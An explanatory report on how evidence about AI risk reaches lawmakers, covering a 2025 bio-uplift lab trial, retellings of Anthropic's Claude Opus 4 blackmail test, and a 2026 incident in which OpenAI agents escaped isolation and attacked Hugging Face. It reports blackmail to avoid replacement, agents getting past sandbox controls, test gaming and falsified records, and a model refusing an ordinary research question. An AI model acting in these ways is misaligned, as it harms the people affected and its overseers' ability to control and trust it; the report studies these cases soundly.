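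The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

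Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main measure would be how many people completed all three "core" tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The other results slightly favored AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On the easiest core task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. Active Site's plain-language summary reports this finding as 16 out of 17.

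The publications also contain three estimates of the overall effect, which are easy to confuse. Each is a ratio of success rates, so 1 means AI made no difference and 2 means it doubled the rate.

| What the ratio describes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks, from a direct count | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing the core tasks, from a model that uses data on all five tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
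| Success on a "typical" task of this kind, from the same model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Two of the intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence. The estimates of 1.32 and 1.42 use more data than the direct count, but they come from an analysis that Hong and colleagues added afterwards because so few people had finished. That analysis therefore deserves less weight than one planned from the start.

### Three headlines for one result

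The trial gives no reason to think that AI helped novices complete the core tasks, but it could easily have missed a real benefit. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least as strong, usually less than 5% of the time. In this trial, if AI made no difference, chance would still give the AI group a result at least this good about 76% of the time (p = 0.759). A newspaper headline such as "AI has no effect on novices in the lab" would be misleading, because failing to find an effect is different from finding that there is none.

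A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI really had doubled the odds, about two in three such trials would have reported "no significant difference". Five people succeeded in the internet group and four in the AI group. The AI group would have needed about 13 successes for the difference to pass the usual 5% threshold.

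The everyday meaning of "significant" can also mislead readers. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says of the trial that AI provided "no significant uplift". This is correct in the statistical sense, but many readers will take it to mean that any help was too small to matter. The article does give the number of people who finished, which is the best protection against that mistake.

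The headline "AI makes novices 40% better in the lab" reports the estimate of 1.42 but omits the interval, which runs from a 26% lower success rate to one more than two and a half times as high. It also sounds as if AI made people 40% more likely to produce a virus, although the figure is for a single typical task. And it omits the low starting point. Even if AI raised the 6.6% success rate on the core tasks by 40%, only about 9% of people would complete them. An explainer can still use the figure by writing that AI probably helped somewhat with individual tasks, with a best guess of 40% and a real possibility that it didn't help at all.

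"Trial too small to tell" is the most cautious of the three headlines, and it fits the main measure well. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's. But the headline leaves out what the trial did establish. AI probably multiplied the success rate on a typical task by no more than about 2.6, which is evidence against the idea that a chatbot from 2025 could quickly turn most beginners into competent virologists. The trial also showed how rarely novices succeed without help, which experts had disagreed about.

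A fairer headline might be "AI gave novices little help in 2025 lab trial, but a moderate benefit is possible".

### Good answers on a screen, failures in the laboratory

Another study that month seemed to find the opposite. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also did better than experts who had only the internet.

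The two studies can both be right, because one tested answers on a computer and the other tested work in a laboratory. A fourfold gain can also leave people with a low score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, novices with AI scored 28% and leading experts 22%, according to Hindustan Times. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, which suggests that the novices often failed to get, recognise or use the models' best answers.

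Scale Labs, one of the organisations behind the computer-based study, introduced it by claiming that "Years of study in biology can, in some cases, be approximated in hours". The words "in some cases" are important because years of study also teach people to carry out experiments and notice when they go wrong, and the study didn't test these skills.

There is very little other laboratory evidence. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten employees who had no laboratory experience, and the researchers saw some signs that AI helped. With so few people, one unusually capable participant could have produced the same pattern.

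Many people attribute the gap between on-screen and laboratory results to *tacit knowledge*, meaning skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. In the Active Site trial, participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because copying a movement is easier than following a description of one. If novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, better chatbots may not help them much.

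Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue in a 2025 RAND publication that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to people without formal training who completed complex technical projects from written sources. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, agree and distinguish basic laboratory skills from expert judgment. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn the basic manual skills with supervision and weeks without it, but years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills.

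The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. Jia and colleagues also note that many students and amateurs learn laboratory work, but most students have teachers, and the participants did not. The claim about the simplest routes to misuse matters most for policy and is the hardest for outsiders to check, because nobody should publish the details.

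Wrong advice from the models may explain more of the failures than poor laboratory skills do. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for a task that began with choosing the right materials from a list, which people could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 participants had requested the correct materials and only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made the practical work seem to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate in the practical part was therefore up to 41% (12 out of 29).

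This weakens the argument that novices will remain incapable because they lack tacit knowledge, since companies can correct bad advice by improving their models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. But the 29 may have been more able than the others, and a correct answer from a newer model doesn't show that a novice would act on it successfully, which only another trial could test.

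### What forecasters made of the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median forecast for completing the core tasks was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it.

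Virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists mainly overestimated how good novices are. Their forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, which is close to the 1.32-fold increase that Hong and colleagues later estimated. Because of this, and because the groups were small, the results are weak grounds for policymakers to trust forecasters over virologists.

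The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty kept the same estimate, and nine raised theirs.

These forecasts are the only evidence that deals directly with the last step, from skill to attacks, and they are opinions about a very rare event. When the forecasters imagined a new trial in which AI raised novices' success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. A headline such as "AI makes bioterrorism five times more likely" would therefore be wrong even if a future trial found that effect in the laboratory.

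### What "cannot rule out" means

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Until then, they could point to biology benchmarks on which the models did worse than experts. Once the models overtook the experts, the benchmarks no longer provided evidence of safety. "Cannot rule out" therefore meant that the companies had lost this evidence, not that they had found the models to be dangerous.

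On the evidence of the Active Site trial, nobody can rule out that AI doubles a novice's success rate on a typical laboratory task, or that it lowers that rate by a quarter. Many readers will still take the phrase "cannot rule out" as an admission that the company tested its model and found it could help make a weapon.

The phrase makes more sense as a reason for precaution. A company that waits for a trial to prove the danger may have to spend months building safeguards while its model is already in use. Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, argues in his METR post that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, and think about which results would trigger their use. He accepts that a company could run a somewhat higher risk for a few months if misuse is unlikely and it can still tighten the safeguards, a condition that excludes open-weight models.

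Precaution can also hinder legitimate research. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused an ordinary research question about clinical samples on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and all the open-weight models in the comparison answered it. One question can't show how often this happens, but a refusal adds little security when other models answer the same question.

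A brief can avoid the misunderstanding by explaining what the company did and didn't find:

> The company's tests no longer show that its model is too weak to help a novice, so the company has added safeguards. The tests don't show how much the model would help in a laboratory.

### What is known about the models of 2026

The system cards that companies published in 2026 contain more evidence about answering questions and writing plans than about laboratory work. In a trial described in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates who used AI earned 64% of the available points for planning a catastrophic biological scenario, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on questions about laboratory protocols, below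 the experts' 54%.

Anthropic reported "significant uplift" and Active Site reported "no significant uplift", but the studies differed in several ways. Anthropic tested newer models, and it also used experts instead of novices and had them write plans instead of doing experiments. An aide who reads only the two findings might mistakenly attribute the difference to the newer models alone. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts, although experts may be the first people AI could help to do something dangerous.

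No laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as something for the future. These trials are slow to run. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still a good guide. He considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the Active Site trial cost only $1.9 million.

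### A paragraph for a minister

The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Suppose a minister has to decide whether the lab should pay for a new trial. At the price of the last one, it would cost less than 2% of the public money. That argument belongs under options, with the alternatives, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The minister also faces the evidence dilemma, because safeguards may be needed before the trial is finished. The paragraph on the findings could read:

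We do not know how much today's AI models would help a novice make a biological weapon. In the largest laboratory trial, in summer 2025, 153 beginners attempted tasks similar to parts of making a virus. Four of the 77 who had AI as well as the internet completed the main tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out that AI doubles the success rate, but a much larger effect is unlikely. AI may have helped a little with individual tasks. The trial did not cover experienced biologists, obtaining materials or any model released since. Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that misled these beginners. AI companies have added safeguards because they cannot rule out that their models would help. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the models are dangerous.

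## How laboratory demonstrations of deceptive models are retold to lawmakers

Evidence that models may deceive people or resist control more often reaches policymakers as a story than as success rates, the usual form for evidence on biological weapons. The best-known story dates from May 2025, when Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test. Within eight months, members of the US Congress and the House of Lords had retold it without most of the conditions that explain the result.

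### What Anthropic tested

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports that its staff asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The instructions also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

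Claude attempted blackmail more often when the emails implied that the new system did not share Claude's values. It still did so in 84% of runs when the new system shared those values and was more capable. But that rate comes from a scenario that Anthropic designed so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

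Anthropic adds that such behaviour is difficult to elicit and doesn't seem to affect ordinary use. It found no sign of hidden goals, and the model reasoned and acted openly in these tests, so this famous example of a "deceptive" model actually shows coercion. Anthropic concluded that its findings did not amount to a major new risk. Readers may discount that judgment because the company had a product to release, but they still need to know about the two choices.

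### From the system card to the headlines

The press reported the test within a day. Nolan (2025) covered it for Fortune in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*. Someone who saw only the headline would think the model had threatened a real engineer. The summary below it mentions a "fictional test", and Nolan later writes that the model was "denied ethical options", which is the most important condition.

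Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned the fictional emails but replaced the 84% blackmail rate with "on multiple occasions". PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the rate in its headline but left out the scenario there. The headline also quoted outside evaluators who had found more strategic deception in the model than in any other frontier model they had studied. They had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 that was far too ready to follow harmful instructions, a fault Anthropic says it later reduced.

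### In Congress and the House of Lords

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, described the test to a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). He kept the fictional company, called the set-up "an extreme experimental situation" and said that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world. He left out the 84% figure and the two choices. He also changed the engineer to an executive, perhaps because he was also thinking of a second blackmail study that Anthropic published that month. He added that models from every major AI company behaved similarly when tested.

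Clark then argued that the United States could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China, and recommended export controls on chips and more money for government testing. The blackmail test is a reason to test models, but it has no bearing on whether China can manage the risk.

Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark about the test at the same hearing. According to the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), Dunn stressed that it was an experiment. But he called the model "ChatGPT 4, Claude", although ChatGPT is made by OpenAI, and changed the engineer's title to "chief engineer". He also described the model as trying to avoid being turned off "despite clear instructions to the contrary". No such instructions appear in the system card. Dunn may have been thinking of an experiment by Palisade Research, in which models sometimes overwrote a shutdown command while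 working on maths problems.

Dunn asked whether he should worry that his own computer might use his banking data against him. Clark told him not to, because AI companies study such behaviour and publish what they find. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, approved of publishing the research but objected that this didn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry. Clark could have told Dunn that the model in the experiment had no other way to avoid replacement, and that it attempted blackmail in most runs of one version. Dunn needed both facts, though only the first is reassuring. Dunn then asked whether Chinese models could act one way for six months and then another. Clark answered that it is possible to plant such hidden behaviour in a model and very hard to find it, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

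Lord Goldsmith told the story in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, in a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. In his one-sentence version, an Anthropic system in an experiment tried to blackmail "its managing engineer" when told it would be shut down. He offered this as "a glimpse of what losing control looks like", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), then called on the government to acknowledge AI's existential risk and support a prohibition on superintelligence. In a debate on pausing superintelligence, reprinted in lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI*, the Bishop of Hereford spoke of "early experimental examples of super AI" that had threatened "their programmers", although Claude Opus 4, the model in the blackmail experiment, was a commercial model well short of superintelligence.

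| Version | Invented scenario | Only two choices | How often | Which model | Anthropic's caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Yes | Yes | 84% in one variant | Claude Opus 4, and earlier models less often | Yes |
| Fortune headline | No | No | No | "Anthropic's new AI model" | No |
| PC Gamer headline | No | No | 84%, no variant given | "Claude AI" | No |
| Clark's testimony | Yes | No | "In some scenarios" | Claude Opus 4 and other companies' models | Some |
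| Dunn's question | "Experiment" | No | No | "ChatGPT 4, Claude" | No |
| Lord Goldsmith | "Experiment" | No | No | "An Anthropic AI system" | No |
| Bishop of Hereford | "Experimental" | No | No | "Super AI" | No |

Unlike the two headlines, all three politicians made clear that they were describing an experiment. But none of them mentioned the two choices, and neither did Clark, whose company had designed the test. An experiment can closely resemble ordinary use, so listeners can't tell from the word "experiment" alone how unusual this one was.

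Advocates use such examples because the general argument about loss of control is abstract. Listeners have to accept that training can instil the wrong goal, that a capable system may pursue that goal against its developers' wishes, and that the developers may fail to stop it. The blackmail story has a threat and a victim, and a politician can repeat it in a sentence. Dunn immediately related it to his own bank account. Campaigners such as ControlAI, whose support two peers acknowledged in a later debate, have good reason to value such examples.

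### The comparison with talking apes

Some of the strongest criticism of this research comes from inside the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

The ape research started with remarkable anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who lived with the animals wrote down the most impressive moments but didn't ask how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted many of the signs. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammar. Funders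 withdrew after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the scheming studies: reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely claimed to him that it was blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

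Summerfield and colleagues argue that Anthropic's blackmail research shows that models can produce harmful behaviour but is little guide to how likely they are to do so in the real world. Anthropic acknowledges in its published materials that the scenario ruled out other ways to meet the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how the actor behaves off stage. They also suggest testing whether an innocuous story would produce the same pattern. For example, a model instructed to recommend one dessert but told that another is better might waver between them, just as a model wavers between conflicting instructions to finish a task and to shut down.

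The 84% figure from the blackmail test comes from repeated runs, so it is more than an anecdote, and Anthropic varied what the emails implied about the replacement's values. The objection that the scenario is contrived is much stronger. Anthropic warns that a model may recognise a fictional scenario and act differently than it would in a real one. It might behave better because it detects a test, or worse because it treats the scenario as a drama and plays a role in it.

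The usual reply is that the test is an existence proof. If someone claims that safety training prevents a model from ever blackmailing anyone, a single counterexample disproves the claim, even one from an artificial setting. Developers can also use an extreme scenario to find a weakness before ordinary users encounter it.

This is a good defence of running the test, but it doesn't justify every lesson people draw from it. An existence proof shows that something can happen, not how often it will. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that grave danger doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence, because unreliable claims would damage the whole field's credibility. They don't dismiss the danger, and they accept that rapid progress in AI sometimes justifies publishing rougher results early. A politician can accept both sides of this argument by treating the blackmail test as a reason to study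 AI agents, but not as an estimate of what those agents will do at work.

### When agents under test reached real systems

No real person could come to harm in Anthropic's test. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Accounts of the break-in differ most on why it happened.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased internal research model and calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company also concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also drew on the company's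 technical report, but emphasised that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. A month later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found instead that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked, not to steal answers. Better protection for the answers would not have removed the motive to learn about the scoring.

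Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining agents' messages and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, which left them with no legitimate way to succeed. The blackmail test was designed to put Claude in the same position.

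Like the 84%, the figure of 700 agents needs a denominator, and a speaker's choice of denominator could make the incident sound rare or nearly universal. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent took part. But at the height of the attack, the participants included the vast majority of agents then using the shared message board.

The investigators' account also has limits. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and these agents were "often unreliable". They also admit that some of their judgment calls reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. Their finding about motive depends partly on the agents' written reasoning, which Summerfield and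 colleagues warn may only partly reflect what produces a model's behaviour, so a faithful summary has to keep the word "seemed".

Lawmakers emphasised different causes. On 31 July, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote of models "autonomously attacking" Hugging Face and of OpenAI's apparent failure to stop them in real time, which is close to the other accounts. In September, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, described a "campaign to evade its safeguards and monitoring" and "rogue operations". His wording could suggest that the agents aimed to escape control, whereas the investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to pass a test. Representative Greg Casar pointed to "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices", meaning that OpenAI had not isolated its models properly.

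Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* has "rogue AI agents" in its headline and opens with Senator Josh Hawley's investigation. Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" and accused it of redacting important details. He was criticising OpenAI's own technical report, which the investigators had not seen before publication, so their statement about redactions doesn't settle whether his accusation is true.

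### More credible, or merely merged

The incident makes it harder to dismiss every laboratory demonstration as fiction, because agents took harmful steps outside their tasks against a real company. But it doesn't confirm the blackmail result, because the investigators describe agents trying to pass a test, not to avoid replacement. It more closely resembles a chess experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, in which OpenAI's model o3 tried to cheat by rewriting the board in 74% of games. The incident therefore supports demonstrations of cheating more than demonstrations of self-preservation. The investigators also found deception, in the form of small-scale falsification, in roughly 7% of the agent records they evaluated.

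Politicians have also combined different kinds of evidence. Hawley said he would investigate the hacking "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", CyberScoop reported. His letter cited warnings by AI experts, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Those warnings may be right, but they are predictions, and the incident supports only part of them. Baroness Foster had combined evidence in a similar way in the Lords debate on superintelligence in January. As an example of harm already under way, she cited a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack that used Anthropic's model, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In that case people misused a model, which is different from losing control of one.

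Readers can also confuse separate incidents. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later identified incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, an outside evaluator, as separate. OpenAI also said that its newer model, Astra, was not involved. The opening paragraph of Blumenthal's letter moves from the attack to Astra's alleged faults, so a hurried reader could easily blame Astra for the attack. Retellings also need to separate opinions from findings. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but presented this as a personal view.

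### The least a retelling must include

A faithful retelling has to state whether the people and systems were real, which model was involved and when, what its task was, and what other choices it had. It should give the frequency with its denominator, or state that nobody knows it. It also needs any condition that made the behaviour more likely, such as reduced safeguards, and the researchers' main caveat. If the motive is an inference, the speaker should make that clear. All this fits into a short speech:

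In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a scenario set at a fictional company, where its only options were to blackmail an engineer or accept being replaced. In one version of the test, it attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading its case.

In July 2026, about 700 of the tens of thousands of AI agents in an OpenAI security test joined an attack on a real company, Hugging Face. The attack was outside their task, and their safeguards had been reduced. Independent investigators think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, but this is an inference from incomplete records.

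## How far policy understanding trails the research

Congress heard about Anthropic's blackmail test about a month after the company published it. A finding usually takes much longer to influence a law, because the process involves more steps. Researchers carry out and publish a study, a panel combines it with other work, somebody briefs officials, drafters write a legal text, and the text eventually takes effect. Companies release new models while this process is under way.

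### From experiment to law

Research about policymakers faces the same delays. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed US state legislators between December 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). The journal received the paper in January 2025 and published it in January 2026, four years after the survey. The survey found broad support for AI regulation in both parties, but according to the paper, the parties were moving apart by the time it appeared.

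The table gives a quick and a slow example of each stage.

| Stage | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack | The Active Site laboratory trial took more than a year |
| Publication | Anthropic published the blackmail test when it released the model | The survey by Jacobson and colleagues took four years to appear |
| Synthesis | The first, interim AI safety report took six months | An IPCC assessment takes about six years |
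| Briefing | Clark described the blackmail test to a House committee after a month | Lord Goldsmith told the House of Lords about it after nearly eight months |
| Drafting | Newsom signed SB 53 three months after his expert group reported | California took 19 months to get from introducing SB 1047 to signing SB 53 |
| Entry into force | Biden's 2023 order gave officials 90 days to start requiring reports | Illinois passed its audit rule in 2026, but the audits start in 2028 |

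The quick examples add up to about 13 months, and synthesis takes nearly half of that time. Officials can skip that stage by reading a system card the day it comes out, but then they have only one company's account and nothing to compare it with.

### Seventeen months for one test score

A single score on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, shows how the delays add up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs the test. The problems typically take a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 safety report that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved about 25% of them.

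OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The safety report came out on 3 February 2026 and was meant to inform a summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). No known law depends on this score, so the last two rows of the next table are hypothetical. They assume that an aide heard the figure in February and that a state bill then moved as fast as SB 1047 did.

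| Stage | Date | Months since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Study and publication | August 2025, at the earliest | 0 |
| Synthesis | 3 February 2026 | 6 |
| Briefing | Later in February 2026 | 6 |
| Drafting | February to September 2026 | 13 |
| Entry into force | January 2027, like the New York and Illinois laws | 17 |

Nobody in this example works slowly. Even so, the law would take effect nearly a year and a half after the test.

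### What happened to the score in the meantime

Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark contains research-level problems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 6.3% of Tier 4 and most leading models solved none. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 19%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

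The first and last scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, out of 50. These changes can explain only a little of the rise. Even if o4-mini could not have scored on any of those 19 problems, its three correct answers would have been about 10% of the remaining 31. Some of the improvement may also come from Epoch AI giving models ten times as much text to work with from November 2025.

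Another reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. But Epoch AI found that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro had solved at least once were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see. This is mildly reassuring about the older model but doesn't settle whether access to the problems helped Astra.

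### A February reader in September

An aide who still relied on the February report in September 2026 would have thought that leading models solved about a quarter of FrontierMath. The aide would also have read an expert forecast of a 50% chance that models would solve 55% of the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. A model that solves nearly all the research-level problems has very probably passed both marks already.

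Bengio and colleagues also wrote that most experts thought AI could not solve mathematics problems that require novel insight. By August, 25% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The increase would have surprised the aide, though some of it may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit using AI.

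Some of the report's numbers were already out of date when it came out, two months after its cut-off for evidence. The best result it gives for software tasks is 50% success on tasks of "just over two hours", but in late 2025 METR had already estimated more than twice that length for Claude Opus 4.5. The report also lists Gemini 3 Pro among current models, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives that model 38% on the easier tiers, well above the 25% the aide would have remembered.

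Other statements in the report had held up better. The report said that AI could not carry out projects lasting several days on its own, and OpenAI's agents were still failing at many research tasks that take a person two to four hours. It also said that current systems could not cause a loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face attack doesn't contradict that, because OpenAI stopped its agents. But an aide who remembered only that current systems can't cause a loss of control would have been badly prepared for the news in July.

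The report's general points were the safest to rely on. It warned that models do well at some hard tasks while failing at easy ones, and that test scores overstate practical usefulness. Its scenarios for 2030 were so broad that nothing in 2026 could have contradicted them.

### What surveys of officials found

Even an up-to-date report would not help officials who have never learned the basics. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in US counties, municipalities and townships, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Across both surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to study the subject.

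Their opinions still changed quickly. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. In 2022, about as many officials expected AI's long-term effects to be good as bad. A year later, 55% expected bad effects and 22% good ones. ChatGPT had come out in between, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes. Nothing suggests that the officials had learned much about how AI works in that year, so a rise in support for regulation is a poor measure of understanding.

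The survey of state legislators is weaker evidence, because only 129 of the 7,355 legislators who received the invitation took part, about 2%. They came from 44 states and were fairly representative, though Republicans were slightly overrepresented. Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with studies of bills passed between 2019 and 2022, and concluded that deference to nonpartisan experts had helped the parties cooperate. The best time for researchers to explain AI may have been before most legislators were interested in it.

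García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the 70 or so UK parliamentarians she had briefed by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had occasionally used a chatbot, for instance to help with a speech. She did not test them, and people who agree to a briefing may know either more or less than their colleagues.

Her anecdotes are more informative than the percentage. They describe beliefs that a newer test score would not have corrected. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Some people thought that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. A staff member thought ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and that the recipes weren't very good.

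None of these results shows what officials know now. The two surveys date from 2021 to 2023, and García Martínez's estimate predates the incidents of July 2026. The results also should not be combined into a trend, because they covered different people in different countries.

### A threshold as a picture of the technology

A technical fact can also go out of date after drafters write it into law. A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, set the threshold for its reporting requirement at 10^26.

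Drafters chose training computation partly because it predicts performance. Researchers have found that when developers use ten times as much, models improve by a fairly predictable amount. These "scaling laws" have held for models of very different sizes, but they are patterns in past results, and they predict scores on technical measures rather than how dangerous a model is.

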